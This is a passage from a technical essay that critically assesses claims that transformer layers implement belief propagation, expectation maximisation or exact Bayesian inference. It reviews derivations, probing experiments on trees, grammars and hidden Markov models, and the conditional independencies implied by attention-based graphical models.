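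The network also used ReLU units rather than the theorem's sigmoid units. Coppola concedes that the ReLU network reached the right outputs by "some" route, and that its internal values need not be those of belief propagation. Accurate marginals are also weak evidence that a network runs a particular algorithm. In *Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models by Graph Neural Networks* (2018), trained graph networks compared favourably with belief propagation on graphs with loops, so a network can learn to infer well without reproducing that algorithm.

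In a separate set of 500 trials on small graphs with loops, Coppola ran belief propagation directly, without a transformer. It converged every time, with an average error of at most 0.0036 on each of the five graph types. The program for these trials must have used the factor tables, because otherwise it could not have come so close to the exact marginals.

### Can a reading that fits any weights explain anything?

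A theorem that holds for every set of weights also holds for a network with random weights, which can't predict the next word. So the theorem can't explain what training adds or why one trained model is better than another. The proof method would work for any layer. If a layer computes a function $g$, we can define an algorithm whose update is $g$ and a graph that stores the parameters of $g$, then prove that the layer runs the algorithm on the graph.

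A universal description can still be useful if it lets us apply known theorems, but those for belief propagation do not carry over to Coppola's update. These theorems, which include exactness on trees and the link between fixed points and the Bethe free energy, assume recipient exclusion and messages computed from the factors. Coppola's update has neither. The theorems also assume a fixed graph, while Coppola's changes with every layer, so each graph gets only one round, which carries evidence across a single link.

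*Local Inconsistency Resolution* (Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues, 2026) shows that a broad identification between algorithms can be useful. Its framework represents a model as a set of probability statements that may conflict, and repeatedly reduces the conflict in one part by adjusting some of the parameters. Belief propagation, expectation maximisation and several training methods are all special cases, which differ in the part of the model they work on and what they can change. This breadth alone would prove little, but applying the framework to GFlowNets, which are networks trained to sample objects in proportion to a reward, also led to a new loss function that made training converge better.

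*Transformer Architectures as Complete Bayes Processes* (Yang, 2026) proves that a transformer performs exact posterior inference if its internal updates satisfy a condition, derived from Bayes' rule, on a joint distribution. The premise is close to the conclusion, so the theorem does little to show that real transformers are Bayesian. But a given network can fail the condition, so one could in principle test for it. Coppola's theorem offers no such test because it holds for every set of weights.

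These claims are appealing partly because of their vocabulary. An online notebook, *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), criticizes the field's names for reviving what Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming part of a program after what its author hopes it does. "Belief" and "message" carry the same risk, because an entry of the residual stream can be called a belief without being a probability.

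### Attention as a precision-weighted average

Fu makes a more limited claim and starts from a real belief-propagation equation. The model gives each token $x_i$ a continuous hidden vector $z_i$, and the hidden vectors depend on each other through an unknown hierarchy with a single root cause. Fu replaces this hierarchy with factors between pairs of hidden vectors, which is already an approximation. The max-product message from $j$ to $i$ is then

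$$m_{j\to i}(z_i)=\max_{z_j}\Big[\phi_{ji}(z_j,z_i)\prod_{k\neq i}m_{k\to j}(z_j)\Big].$$

The condition $k\neq i$ is recipient exclusion. The belief about $z_i$ is the product of its incoming messages, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Fu assumes that each position stores only the vector that maximises this belief.

To find that vector, Fu approximates each log-message by a quadratic around its own peak $\hat z_{ji}$. If $H_{ji}$ is the curvature there, the belief is highest at

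$$\hat z_i=\Big(\sum_jH_{ji}\Big)^{-1}\sum_jH_{ji}\,\hat z_{ji}.$$

For Gaussian messages this is exact, and $H_{ji}$ is the message's precision. Next, Fu assumes that each message is equally sharp in every direction, so that $H_{ji}$ becomes a single number $\alpha_{ji}$. The matrix formula then reduces to an ordinary weighted average:

$$\hat z_i=\frac{\sum_j\alpha_{ji}\,\hat z_{ji}}{\sum_j\alpha_{ji}}.$$

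Sharp messages get large weights and vague ones get small weights. This has the form of attention, and Fu completes the match by setting $\alpha_{ji}=\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)$ and $\hat z_{ji}=W_V\hat z_j$. (Fu also includes an indicator for whether two variables are linked at all, and merges it into the weight.)

The steps up to the weighted average follow from the stated approximations, but the last step does not follow from anything before it. In max-product inference, the factor and the other incoming messages determine both where a message peaks and how sharp it is. Fu instead sets both to the values that attention uses. This removes exclusion, because $W_V\hat z_j$ depends on everything that $j$ has received, including the message from $i$. It also removes the pair's own factor, since the assigned peak is the same for every recipient.

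A suitable factor can justify the value matrix in one direction. If $\phi_{ji}$ is highest when $z_i=W_Vz_j$, then under the Gaussian approximation the message from $j$ to $i$ peaks at $W_V$ times the vector of $j$. The message from $i$ to $j$ uses the same factor, so it peaks at $W_V^{-1}$ times the vector of $i$. The two directions therefore use the same matrix only if $W_V$ is its own inverse.

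When $j=i$, the attention formula also loses the message that a variable sends itself in Fu's equations. That message always carries the variable's original evidence, which peaks at the token's embedding. The attention formula replaces it with $W_V\hat z_i$, a transformed copy of the latest estimate.

An example with two Gaussian variables shows both effects. Suppose the evidence places $z_1$ at 4 and $z_2$ at 0, each with precision 1, and a factor with precision 1 pulls them together. Each correct message then has precision 0.5. The table keeps these precisions fixed and sets $W_V$ to the identity.

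| Round | Max-product | No exclusion | No exclusion, latest estimate as own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| 1 | 2.67, 1.33 | 2.67, 1.33 | 2.67, 1.33 |
| 2 | 2.67, 1.33 | 3.11, 0.89 | 2.22, 1.78 |
| 3 | 2.67, 1.33 | 2.96, 1.04 | 2.07, 1.93 |
| Limit | 2.67, 1.33 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

All three calculations give the exact answer after one round. In later rounds, without exclusion, each variable receives its own evidence back and moves towards it. If the latest estimate also replaces the original evidence, the two variables end up at the same value, which erases the difference between the tokens. Fu's update has no residual connection, which would keep part of the original vector in the sum.

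Attention also discards the belief's precision. Messages centered at 1 and 3, with precisions of 3 and 1, have a precision-weighted average of 1.5 and a total precision of 4. If both precisions are ten times higher, the average is still 1.5, but the total precision is 40. The softmax divides by this total, so attention outputs 1.5 in both cases. In max-product inference, the sender's precision helps determine how much weight its next message should get. A transformer would have to encode the precision elsewhere in its vectors.

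Even a perfect version of this derivation would not give marginals, because Fu's layer keeps only the location of a peak. For Gaussian variables the peak is at the mean, but for discrete variables max-product and sum-product can rank different values highest.

### Is depth expectation maximisation?

Each round of expectation maximisation has an E-step, which infers the hidden variables under the current parameters, and an M-step, which chooses the parameters that best fit the result. Fu proposes that the forward pass through layer $l$ is an E-step, which produces an estimate $z^{(l)}$, and that the change from this layer's weights to those of the next is an M-step:

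$$\theta^{(l+1)}=\arg\max_\theta\,\log p(y,z^{(l)}\mid x;\theta).$$

The right-hand side depends on the input $x$, the estimate and the label $y$, but a trained transformer's weights are fixed. If the best parameter value is 1 for one sentence and 3 for another, layer $l+1$ still has to use the same weights for both. Even if the weights could change, a forward pass couldn't carry out this maximisation, because $y$ is what the model has to predict.

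Samiei and colleagues distinguish training from inference using a classifier with an input, an output and parameters. An algorithm can reduce the conflict among these three by adjusting the parameters, which is training, or by adjusting the output, which is inference. A forward pass through a trained transformer performs only inference.

The usual guarantee for expectation maximisation, that each step improves the likelihood, does not apply either. Fu's proof of it relies on an average over the exact posterior of $z$ given both $x$ and $y$, but Fu then replaces this average with a single estimate from one round of approximate message passing.

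Fu recognises that the M-step needs parameters that depend on the input, and proposes a class of "meta-models" in which the network generates some of its parameters as it runs. Self-attention qualifies because its attention weights depend on the text. But Fu has already used these weights in the E-step, as the precisions of the messages, so also calling them new parameters does not supply a separate M-step.

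Except for one that clusters tokens by their final vectors, Fu's experiments test meta-models rather than this account of depth. On artificial data from eight pairs of Gaussian clusters, a linear classifier reached 51.7% accuracy, the best general-purpose version with input-dependent weights reached 68.4%, and a mixture of eight experts, which matched the structure of the data, reached 80.8%. Input-dependent weights clearly help on this task, but the result is not evidence about whether successive layers perform an M-step. The direct test would measure whether the expectation maximisation objective improves from layer to layer, which Fu leaves to future work.

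A transformer could instead perform expectation maximisation by storing the parameter estimates in its activations. Fu cites a proof that transformers can approximate the algorithm on Gaussian mixtures. Since the weights stay fixed during a forward pass, the changing estimates of the mixture's parameters have to be in the token vectors. Both the E-step and the M-step then happen within the forward pass, and the M-step doesn't depend on differences between the layers' weights.

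## Do transformers trained on known graphical models learn to do inference on them?

Training might lead a transformer to perform inference even though its architecture does not guarantee it. Researchers test this by training an ordinary transformer on data generated from a graphical model they specified. Because they know the graphical model, they can compute the exact posterior and compare the transformer's output with it.

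Such a comparison can provide three kinds of evidence. The weakest is that the transformer's outputs match the exact posterior, since any algorithm that computes the posterior would do this. Coppola's two-variable experiment provides only this kind. A more informative kind is that a probe, a small separate model, can predict a particular algorithm's messages or beliefs from the transformer's internal vectors. But the transformer may not use everything a probe can find. To show that it uses a quantity, one has to change that quantity inside the transformer and check that the output changes as the algorithm implies.

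### A tree with adjustable correlations

Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, generated sequences from a binary tree. A root symbol, drawn from a vocabulary of $q$ symbols, produces a pair of children, each child produces another pair, and so on for $\ell$ generations. The $2^\ell$ leaves form the sequence. A fixed table $M_{abc}$ gives the probability that parent $a$ produces the children $b$ and $c$, in that order. Each pair of children has at most one possible parent, so the table and all the leaves together determine the whole tree.

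A filtering parameter $k$ removes correlations from the top of the tree. With $k=0$, the tree is complete. With a larger $k$, the generator draws the $2^k$ symbols at level $k$ independently given the root, each with the same probabilities as in the complete tree, and continues below them as usual. Leaves within a block of $2^{\ell-k}$ keep their strong correlations, but different blocks are related only through the root. With $k=\ell$, all leaves are independent given the root.

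Belief propagation gives exact marginals for every $k$, because the graph is always a tree. BP$_k$ is the version that assumes filtering at level $k$, and different versions can give different answers for the same sequence. For example, suppose a tree has two symbols and four leaves, and both root symbols are equally likely. Parent 0 produces (0, 0) with probability 0.8 and (1, 1) with probability 0.2. Parent 1 produces (0, 1) with probability 0.6 and (1, 0) with probability 0.4. The first leaf is hidden and the others are 0, 0 and 1.

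| Assumed model | Probability that the hidden leaf is 0 |
|---|---|
| Complete tree, $k=0$ | 0.857 |
| $k=1$ | 0.788 |
| Leaves independent given the root, $k=2$ | 0.738 |

A transformer's predictions can therefore reveal which correlations it has learned.

### Predictions on and off the training distribution

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained four-layer encoders with one attention head per layer on trees with $\ell=4$ and $q=4$, so each sequence had 16 tokens. The network had to identify the root in one task and a single masked leaf in the other. With enough training data, it matched the exact algorithm's accuracy on both.

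When tested on data with a different $k$ from the training data, the networks matched the accuracy of BP$_k$ for the training $k$, although that algorithm is no longer optimal there. On sequences of uniformly random symbols, which are very unusual under the tree model, the predicted probabilities for masked leaves still correlated strongly with the exact marginals, but with more scatter than on ordinary sequences.

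Garnier-Brun and colleagues see the accurate probabilities as evidence that the networks spontaneously carry out exact inference, because the networks are trained only on the correct symbol, never on a distribution. This argument is weak for ordinary data, because the training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the true posterior. Any network that minimises it well will therefore predict the right probabilities. The matches on unusual data are stronger evidence, because training did not directly enforce them. They suggest that the network learned the right function of the leaves, but several algorithms compute that function.

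The networks learned the tree from the bottom up. Early in training on complete trees, their predictions were closest to those of BP$_4$, and they then approached those of BP$_k$ with smaller and smaller $k$. A partly trained network therefore approximates exact inference in a simpler model. In the masked task, accuracy on the different test sets changed in clear steps as the network learned each new level.

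### What the layers contain

Garnier-Brun and colleagues averaged the attention weights in the masked task over 10,000 sequences and found that they also reflected the tree. The weights were nearly uniform with $k=4$ and concentrated on nearest neighbours with $k=3$, and smaller values of $k$ produced blocks of about $2^{4-k}$ tokens. On complete trees, successive layers linked larger and larger blocks, in the order that an upward pass of belief propagation combines them. Recognising a known tree in such weights is much easier than recovering an unknown graph from them.

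To test decodability, Garnier-Brun and colleagues froze the trained encoder and trained probes to identify a leaf's ancestors from that leaf's vector alone. Each probe had 64 hidden units and learned from 16,384 labelled sequences. Probes on a given layer were accurate for ancestors up to the corresponding level of the tree and less accurate for higher ones. The pattern remained when the researchers trained the probes on only the first and last positions and tested them on all the others, so memorising each position cannot explain it. In networks trained on filtered data, probes could recover ancestors only up to the level where the filtering began.

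These results show that the information needed for an upward pass becomes available in the right order. However, the probes predict an ancestor's identity, not the message about it, which would be a full distribution when the evidence is incomplete. The study did not alter the internal vectors, so it does not show that the model uses this information to compute its output. Each layer also does not have to handle exactly one level, since three layers performed about as well as four on root classification, though they needed somewhat more data.

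### One pass instead of two

To infer a masked leaf, standard belief propagation sends messages up to the root and back down, which takes about $2\ell$ steps. The trained networks had only $\ell$ layers. Garnier-Brun and colleagues constructed a transformer that needs only $\ell$ layers because it prepares the downward messages during the upward pass.

The four-leaf example shows how this works. Let $x$ be the hidden leaf, $y$ the leaf next to it, $u$ their parent, $v$ the sibling of $u$, and $r$ the root. With $\mu$ for the upward messages and $p_0$ for the root probabilities, the posterior is

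$$P(x)\propto\sum_u\Big(\sum_{r,v}p_0(r)M_{ruv}\,\mu(v)\Big)\Big(\sum_yM_{uxy}\,\mu(y)\Big).$$

The first bracket is the message that $u$ receives from above, which is available only after the upward pass has reached the root. The second bracket depends on the neighbouring leaf alone. The construction therefore computes the second bracket immediately for every possible value of $u$, stores the results in a table, and extends the table upwards:

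$$R_1(u,x)=\sum_yM_{uxy}\,\mu(y),\qquad R_2(r,x)=\sum_{u,v}M_{ruv}\,\mu(v)\,R_1(u,x).$$

At the root, $P(x)\propto\sum_rp_0(r)R_2(r,x)$. These tables are the auxiliary messages. In the example, the only non-zero entries of $R_1$ are $R_1(0,0)=0.8$ and $R_1(1,1)=0.4$. The last two leaves imply that $v=1$, so $R_2(1,0)=0.6\times0.8=0.48$ and $R_2(0,1)=0.2\times0.4=0.08$. The odds are 6 to 1 in favour of $x=0$, which is a probability of 0.857, as in the table above.

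The standard downward pass multiplies a vector by one matrix per level. The construction multiplies the matrices together first, which gives the same result but requires storing $q^2$ numbers per leaf instead of $q$.

In the constructed transformer, attention scores depend only on position. At each level, a leaf attends to the leaves in the sibling subtree, which all hold the same upward message, so averaging leaves the message unchanged. This also enforces recipient exclusion, because the head does not attend to the leaf's own subtree and the upward messages occupy a separate part of the vector. The feed-forward block multiplies messages using the identity $bc=\tfrac12[(b+c)^2-b^2-c^2]$, with ReLU units approximating the squares. For $q=4$ and $\ell=4$, the construction needs vectors with 28 entries, and those in the trained networks had 128.

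Garnier-Brun and colleagues present this as a proof that suitable weights exist, not an explanation of the trained networks, and they did not probe for the auxiliary tables. They also cite formal results by Mei (2024) supporting the idea that convolutional networks can approximate belief propagation on such trees.

Training can lead to different algorithms. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, trained eight-layer decoders to predict the next leaf of a four-level tree. The causal mask does little harm in this task because the last leaf of a finished subtree can attend to the rest of that subtree, so its vector can hold the complete upward message, and unobserved leaves carry no evidence. For a tree with $L$ levels, an upward and a downward pass take $2L-1$ steps. A shortcut that Doshi and colleagues credit to Zhou and colleagues replaces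 the downward pass with a single final step, for a total of $L+1$ steps.

The training data came from two artificial languages with the same upper levels but different lower ones, and some sentences mixed the two. The trained networks had internal vectors consistent with either the two-pass algorithm or the shortcut, depending on the amount of data and the share of mixed text. Both algorithms give the same exact predictions, so the networks' outputs alone could not have distinguished them.

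The evidence for this is indirect. Doshi and colleagues built theoretical networks whose layers store the messages of belief propagation. In both these networks and the trained ones, they measured how similar the representations of a sentence and its translation are at each layer. The similarity is greatest in the middle layers of both, where the theoretical networks store beliefs about the levels that the two languages share. This match supports a layer-by-layer account of the computation, but it does not test whether the trained network uses any particular message.

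### Grammars in which the tree is unknown

The trees above have a fixed shape, so position alone determines which tokens belong together. In a probabilistic context-free grammar, the shape varies from sentence to sentence. Each rule replaces a symbol $A$ with two symbols $B$ and $C$, or with a word, and has a fixed probability. The inside-outside algorithm generalises belief propagation to this case. It computes the inside probability $\alpha(A,i,j)$ that $A$ produces words $i$ to $j$:

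$$\alpha(A,i,j)=\sum_{B,C}\sum_{k=i}^{j-1}P(A\to BC)\,\alpha(B,i,k)\,\alpha(C,k+1,j).$$

A similar recursion gives the outside probability of the rest of the sentence with $A$ in place of those words. The product of the inside and outside probabilities is proportional to the posterior probability that $A$ covers that span.

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, proved that a transformer can run this algorithm. For sentences of up to $L$ words and a grammar with $N$ symbols, their more compact exact construction needs $2L-1$ layers, $N$ heads per layer and vectors with $2NL+1$ entries. An attention head can only add value vectors, so the construction multiplies inside probabilities in the query–key score. But it replaces the softmax with a ReLU, so it does not directly describe a standard head.

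The exact version is also far too large. A grammar learned from the Penn Treebank has about 1,600 symbols, and the treebank's sentences average 25 words. At that size, the exact version would need 49 layers, 1,600 heads and vectors of about 80,000 entries, whereas BERT has 12 layers, 12 heads and vectors of 768 entries. By keeping only the most common symbols and compressing their probabilities, Zhao and colleagues cut the heads to 15 and the vector entries to 1,275, but the compressed version still needs 51 layers. It recovered parse trees with an F1 score of 71.3, compared with 78.8 for the exact one, and its perplexity on masked words rose from 50.8 to 55.5.

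They also proved that the inside-outside algorithm achieves the lowest possible loss on masked words when the text comes from such a grammar, because the algorithm computes the exact posterior. Any other exact method would do equally well, so the theorem alone gives no reason to expect a trained network to compute inside and outside probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues trained encoders on artificial text generated from an English grammar. The text followed English syntax but had no meaning, so the encoders could not learn to use meaning as a shortcut to the parse. A linear probe on a 12-layer encoder recovered parse trees with an F1 score of 71.3, compared with 81.6 for the inside-outside algorithm and less than 41 for probes on the initial word vectors. Other probes predicted the posterior probability of each span from the vectors of its first and last words. The table gives the correlations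 between these predictions and the exact probabilities for sentences from the Penn Treebank.

| Words in span | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

A powerful probe may do some of the computation itself. To measure this, Zhao and colleagues gave each word a random label and trained probes to predict the labels. On the ninth layer, the linear probe reached 80.1% accuracy on real parsing labels and 59.5% on random ones, while the two-layer probe reached 81.0% and 69.3%. Because the two-layer probe was better at predicting random labels, the higher correlations in the right-hand column call for some caution.

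An encoder with only three layers predicted masked words as well as the 12-layer one. The two-layer probe was almost as accurate on the smaller encoder, with a correlation of 0.75 for ten-word spans. This is hard to reconcile with the constructed algorithm, which uses a separate layer for each span length. The encoders clearly hold information related to the exact posterior, but they must obtain it more compactly. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the encoders use this information to make predictions.

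### Belief states in hidden Markov data

A hidden Markov model is a simpler kind of tree. A hidden state changes at random from one step to the next and emits a token each time, so the factor graph is a chain. The belief state $\eta$ is the posterior distribution of the current hidden state given the tokens so far, and it equals the normalised forward message of belief propagation. When the next token is $z$, the exact update is

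$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(z)}}{\eta\,T^{(z)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $T^{(z)}_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and emitting $z$, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next token of such processes. In Mess3, a process with three states and three tokens, the possible belief states form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. A linear map from the 64 entries of the final residual stream to the belief states reproduced this pattern. A map fitted on 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the linear map could not have produced it on its own.

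For Mess3, however, being able to decode the belief state from a network adds little evidence beyond the network's accurate predictions. Mess3 has as many tokens as states, and for almost all parameter values the next-token probabilities determine the belief state. A network that predicts well must therefore contain the same information, though not necessarily in linear form.

A second process, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or (1 if the bits differ), provides a better test. An observer who does not know where the cycle began can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the decoded belief states closely followed those between the true ones ($R^2=0.95$), but followed those between next-token predictions much less closely ($R^2=0.31$). The transformer had kept distinctions that matter only for predicting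 later tokens.

These belief states could be decoded linearly only from the vectors of all layers together, so on this process no single layer contains a complete message in linear form. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the same task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. They note that they did not test whether their transformers use the belief states for Bayesian updating.

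### How attention replaces the recursion

The exact update is recursive, since each step starts from the result of the previous one. An attention layer instead processes all earlier tokens in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 to find out what attention computes instead. They propose that after $d$ tokens it approximates

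$$\bar r_d=\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[P(S_d\mid z_s)-\pi\big],$$

where $S_d$ is the current hidden state and $\pi$ is its distribution before any token is known. Each token contributes a correction that ignores all the other tokens.

In Mess3, the hidden state switches to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and emits its preferred token with probability $\alpha$. Each step multiplies the influence of a past token by $\zeta=1-3x$. For $x=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.6$, $\zeta$ is 0.55. The table shows the belief in a state after a run of its preferred token.

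| Tokens in the run | Exact recursive update | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| 4 | 0.808 | 0.872 |
| Limit | 0.818 | 0.926 |

In the exact update, the effect of a new token depends on the current belief, so repeated tokens add less and less. The separate corrections cannot take this into account. With $\alpha=0.8$, they would add up to 1.06 after two tokens, which is too large to be a probability.

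The formula predicts that the attention weight on a token shrinks by the factor $\zeta$ per step of distance, whatever the tokens are, and that the value vectors point towards the corners of the belief triangle. Piotrowski and colleagues found both in the trained transformers, apart from a difference in scale for the first two token vectors. In the selection-variable reading of attention, such a head has only a prior over positions, which decays exponentially as in ALiBi, and no evidence from matching tokens. Its weights reflect how quickly old observations lose relevance rather than which token the current one is linked to.

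If $x$ is greater than 1/3, $\zeta$ is negative, so a token's correction should change sign with every step. But attention weights cannot be negative. As expected, transformers with one head did worse on such data and represented the belief states incompletely. In transformers with two heads, one head handled the positive corrections, and the other handled the negative ones with value vectors that pointed in the opposite direction.

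The feed-forward block then transforms the sum of corrections into a close approximation of the exact belief state. Wu and Tu instead relate the block to hidden feature variables, and Bal proposed that it acts as an echo correction. Piotrowski and colleagues describe the block's transformation as a smooth nonlinear warping but have no formula for it. Their formula for the attention step fits best when $\alpha$ is between 0.2 and 0.6.

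A deeper transformer does not have to rely on separate corrections. Apart from normalisation, the exact belief after several tokens is a product of matrices, which gives the same result however they are grouped. Layers could in principle multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs and cover 16 tokens in four rounds, but they would have to store matrices instead of vectors. Piotrowski and colleagues did not study this case.

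These results are stronger evidence than a successful probe because the theory predicts the attention weights and value vectors themselves. They show which calculation the attention head performs and how it differs from the exact recursion. But the experiments do not change the represented beliefs, so they do not show whether the output depends on those beliefs in the right way.

### Changing the beliefs inside a transformer

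*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on data generated by two interacting agents, each with its own hidden state and each taking the other's last output as its next input. If the hidden states start out independent, an observer who sees all the inputs and outputs can track them with two separate belief states, because the joint posterior remains a product of the two. This makes it possible to change the belief about one agent without changing the belief about the other.

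Linear probes recovered both belief states from the final residual stream with $R^2$ of at least 0.992. In a test they call belief patching, Ehrlich and colleagues then took the part of the residual stream that represents one agent and replaced its content with the belief from a different token sequence. They calculated the exact next-token probabilities for the new combination of beliefs and compared them with the transformer's output. The patch removed about 98% of the extra error that would have remained if the edit had had no effect. Partial replacements led to intermediate predictions, which suggests that the transformer had learned how predictions depend on beliefs and did not merely store an answer for each belief state.

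This is causal evidence that the transformer uses a belief state to predict the next token. It is not yet evidence for a particular inference algorithm, because the test measured only next-token probabilities. A transformer could calculate the belief at each position from the original tokens instead of updating a belief passed as a message from the previous position. A test of message passing would need to change a message in an early layer and check whether later beliefs change as the exact update requires. Belief patching also failed to steer predictions effectively for some of the processes Ehrlich and colleagues tried.

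*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) reports a related experiment in which a language model has to learn a graph from its prompt. The prompt lists transitions between nodes, and the model predicts a neighbouring node. Replacing the internal vector at the last position with one from a prompt about another graph shifted the predictions towards the other graph. In later layers, the shift extended to links that had never occurred in the original prompt, so the model was not just repeating transitions it had seen there. Adding a single fixed direction to the vectors had a weaker effect, especially on individual links. The experiment shows that internal vectors in later layers control predictions about the graph, but it does not compare them with the messages or beliefs of an exact inference algorithm.

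## Which conditional independencies does the implied graph assert?

For data generated from a known tree or hidden Markov model, the independencies follow from the graph. A transformer trained on ordinary text has no known graph, only the graphs researchers wrote down to derive its layers. Singh and Buckley's graph has hidden links between known tokens, while Wu and Tu's has hidden links between labels that are also hidden. The two graphs imply different independencies, which in both cases depend on which variables we know and which we have summed out.

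### Selections when the tokens are known

In Singh and Buckley's model, no factor contains two selection variables, so their posterior given the tokens is a product with one term per query. The queries' selections are therefore independent of each other given the tokens, which is why the softmax can normalise each row of the attention matrix separately.

Take the earlier three-word example, with a score of 2 between words 1 and 2, 0 between words 1 and 3, and 1 between words 2 and 3, in either direction. If no word can select itself, there are eight joint selections. In one of them, words 1 and 2 select each other and word 3 selects word 2. Its total score is 5, so its probability is

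$$\frac{e^5}{(e^2+1)(e^2+e)(e+1)}=0.471=0.881\times0.731\times0.731,$$

the product of three entries from separate rows.

The independence comes from the choice of prior. Suppose we add a rule that two words may not select each other. Only two joint selections remain, 1→2→3→1 and 1→3→2→1, each with a total score of 3. The probability that word 1 selects word 2 falls from 0.881 to 0.5, and any one selection now determines the other two. A separate softmax for each row cannot compute this joint distribution. Singh and Buckley note that all their models assume a factorised prior, because otherwise the softmax would have to run over exponentially many graphs.

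The two-hop variant treats different tokens' selections as independent, so the probability that $i$ selects $j$ and $j$ selects $k$ is $P_{ij}P_{jk}$. Summing over $j$ gives the $(i,k)$ entry of $P^2$. This is exact only if no token can select itself, since a self-link would make both hops depend on the same selection.

### Labels when the selections are known

In Wu and Tu's model, suppose that we know every selection. Only the ternary factors of selected pairs then have any effect, and the labels have the distribution

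$$p(Z\mid H,w)\propto\prod_i\exp(S_{w_i,Z_i})\prod_c\prod_i\exp\big(T^{(c)}_{Z_i,Z_{H_i^{(c)}}}\big).$$

A label's Markov blanket now consists of the labels of all words that its word selects or that select its word. With three words and one channel, six of the eight joint selections produce a chain and two produce a triangle.

| Selections | Linked labels | Independence between labels |
|---|---|---|
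| 1→2, 2→3, 3→2 | 1–2, 2–3 | 1 and 3, given 2 |
| 1→3, 2→3, 3→1 | 1–3, 2–3 | 1 and 2, given 3 |
| 1→2, 2→1, 3→1 | 1–2, 1–3 | 2 and 3, given 1 |
| 1→2, 2→3, 3→1 | All pairs | None |

The likely selections vary from sentence to sentence, and the independencies vary with them. Statisticians call an independence context-specific if it holds only for particular values of other variables. *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (2013) notes that the structure of an ordinary Bayesian network captures only independencies that hold for every value of the conditioning variables. Undirected graphs have the same limitation. *Learning Markov networks with context-specific independences* (2013) explains that two variables need an edge if they are dependent in even one context, so a single undirected graph cannot encode a whole set of context-specific independencies.

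In Wu and Tu's factor graph, every pair of labels shares a factor, so checking for missing paths reveals no independence between labels. The independencies in the table come from the values of the potentials, which are constant for unselected pairs.

Using several channels makes the graph denser. In a sentence of 20 words, one channel can link at most 20 of the 190 pairs, but ten channels could link all of them. A model with many channels may therefore have no independent labels in a short sentence, even when the selections are known.

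### Summing the selections out

In practice nobody observes the selections. Summing them out leaves the factor $\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(T^{(c)}_{Z_i,Z_j})$ from the earlier derivation for each word $i$ and channel $c$. This factor generally does not split into parts that involve fewer labels, so every label has all the others in its Markov blanket, and the graph implies no independence between labels. The same happens to the tokens in Singh and Buckley's model if we sum out the links.

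As a numerical example, suppose three words each have label A or B, with no unary evidence, and $T$ is 1 for matching labels and 0 otherwise. If all labels match, each word's factor is $2e$, and the product is $8e^3=160.7$. If one label differs, the product is $2(e+1)^2=27.7$. Now suppose word 2 has label A.

| What we know | Probability that word 3 has label A |
|---|---|
| Selections 1→2, 2→3, 3→2; word 1 has A | 0.881 |
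| Selections 1→2, 2→3, 3→2; word 1 has B | 0.881 |
| Selections unknown; word 1 has A | 0.853 |
| Selections unknown; word 1 has B | 0.500 |

When the selections are unknown, word 3 is as likely to be linked to word 1 as to word 2. If those two words have different labels, they have equal and opposite effects on word 3.

Summing out a selection also creates a direct dependence between the words it might have chosen. The factor for word 1 equals a product of pairwise factors. Matching labels add 0.5 to the log-potential for words 1 and 2 and to that for words 1 and 3, but subtract 0.12 from that for words 2 and 3. The last term is negative because word 1 can link to only one of words 2 and 3.

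The selections also depend on each other when the labels are unknown. In this example, learning that word 1 selects word 2 raises the probability that word 2 selects word 1 from 0.5 to 0.512, because the two labels are more likely to match. A separate softmax for each row is therefore exact in Singh and Buckley's model, where the tokens are known, but only approximate in Wu and Tu's.

Fu's graph is also fully connected. The hidden vectors are independent given the unknown hierarchy, but removing the hierarchy from the graph links them all. Fu's pairwise factors would be exact in our three-word example, but with four words the factor for a hidden selection contains a small term that no product of pairwise factors can reproduce.

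### Independence in the approximation

Mean-field beliefs are independent by construction, whatever the graph implies. Xiong and colleagues describe each layer's state in their version of Wu and Tu's model as a factorised posterior. That factorisation comes from the algorithm, so it is not evidence of whether the labels depend on each other.

The beliefs can be correct for every variable and still give the wrong joint distribution. In the earlier two-variable model, with no fields and a coupling of 0.5, each variable is $+1$ with probability 0.5 by symmetry, and mean field gets this right.

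| | $(+,+)$ | $(+,-)$ | $(-,+)$ | $(-,-)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.366 |
| Mean field | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The variables agree with probability 0.731 in the true distribution, but only half the time in the mean-field distribution. The potentials still contain the information about this dependence. If we observe $s_1=+1$ and run the update again, $s_2$ gets a mean of $\tanh0.5=0.462$, which corresponds to the correct probability of 0.731 that $s_2=+1$.

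The same problem arises when an encoder predicts several masked words at once. Suppose the context allows only "New York" and "Los Angeles", with equal probability. The correct prediction at each position gives both possible words a probability of 0.5, but drawing the two words independently produces "New Angeles" a quarter of the time. To avoid this, one can fill in one word and run the encoder again before choosing the other.

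### What a mask removes

In Singh and Buckley's model, a mask acts through the prior to rule out links between some pairs of tokens. Once we sum out the selections, the two tokens in such a pair need not be independent given all the others.

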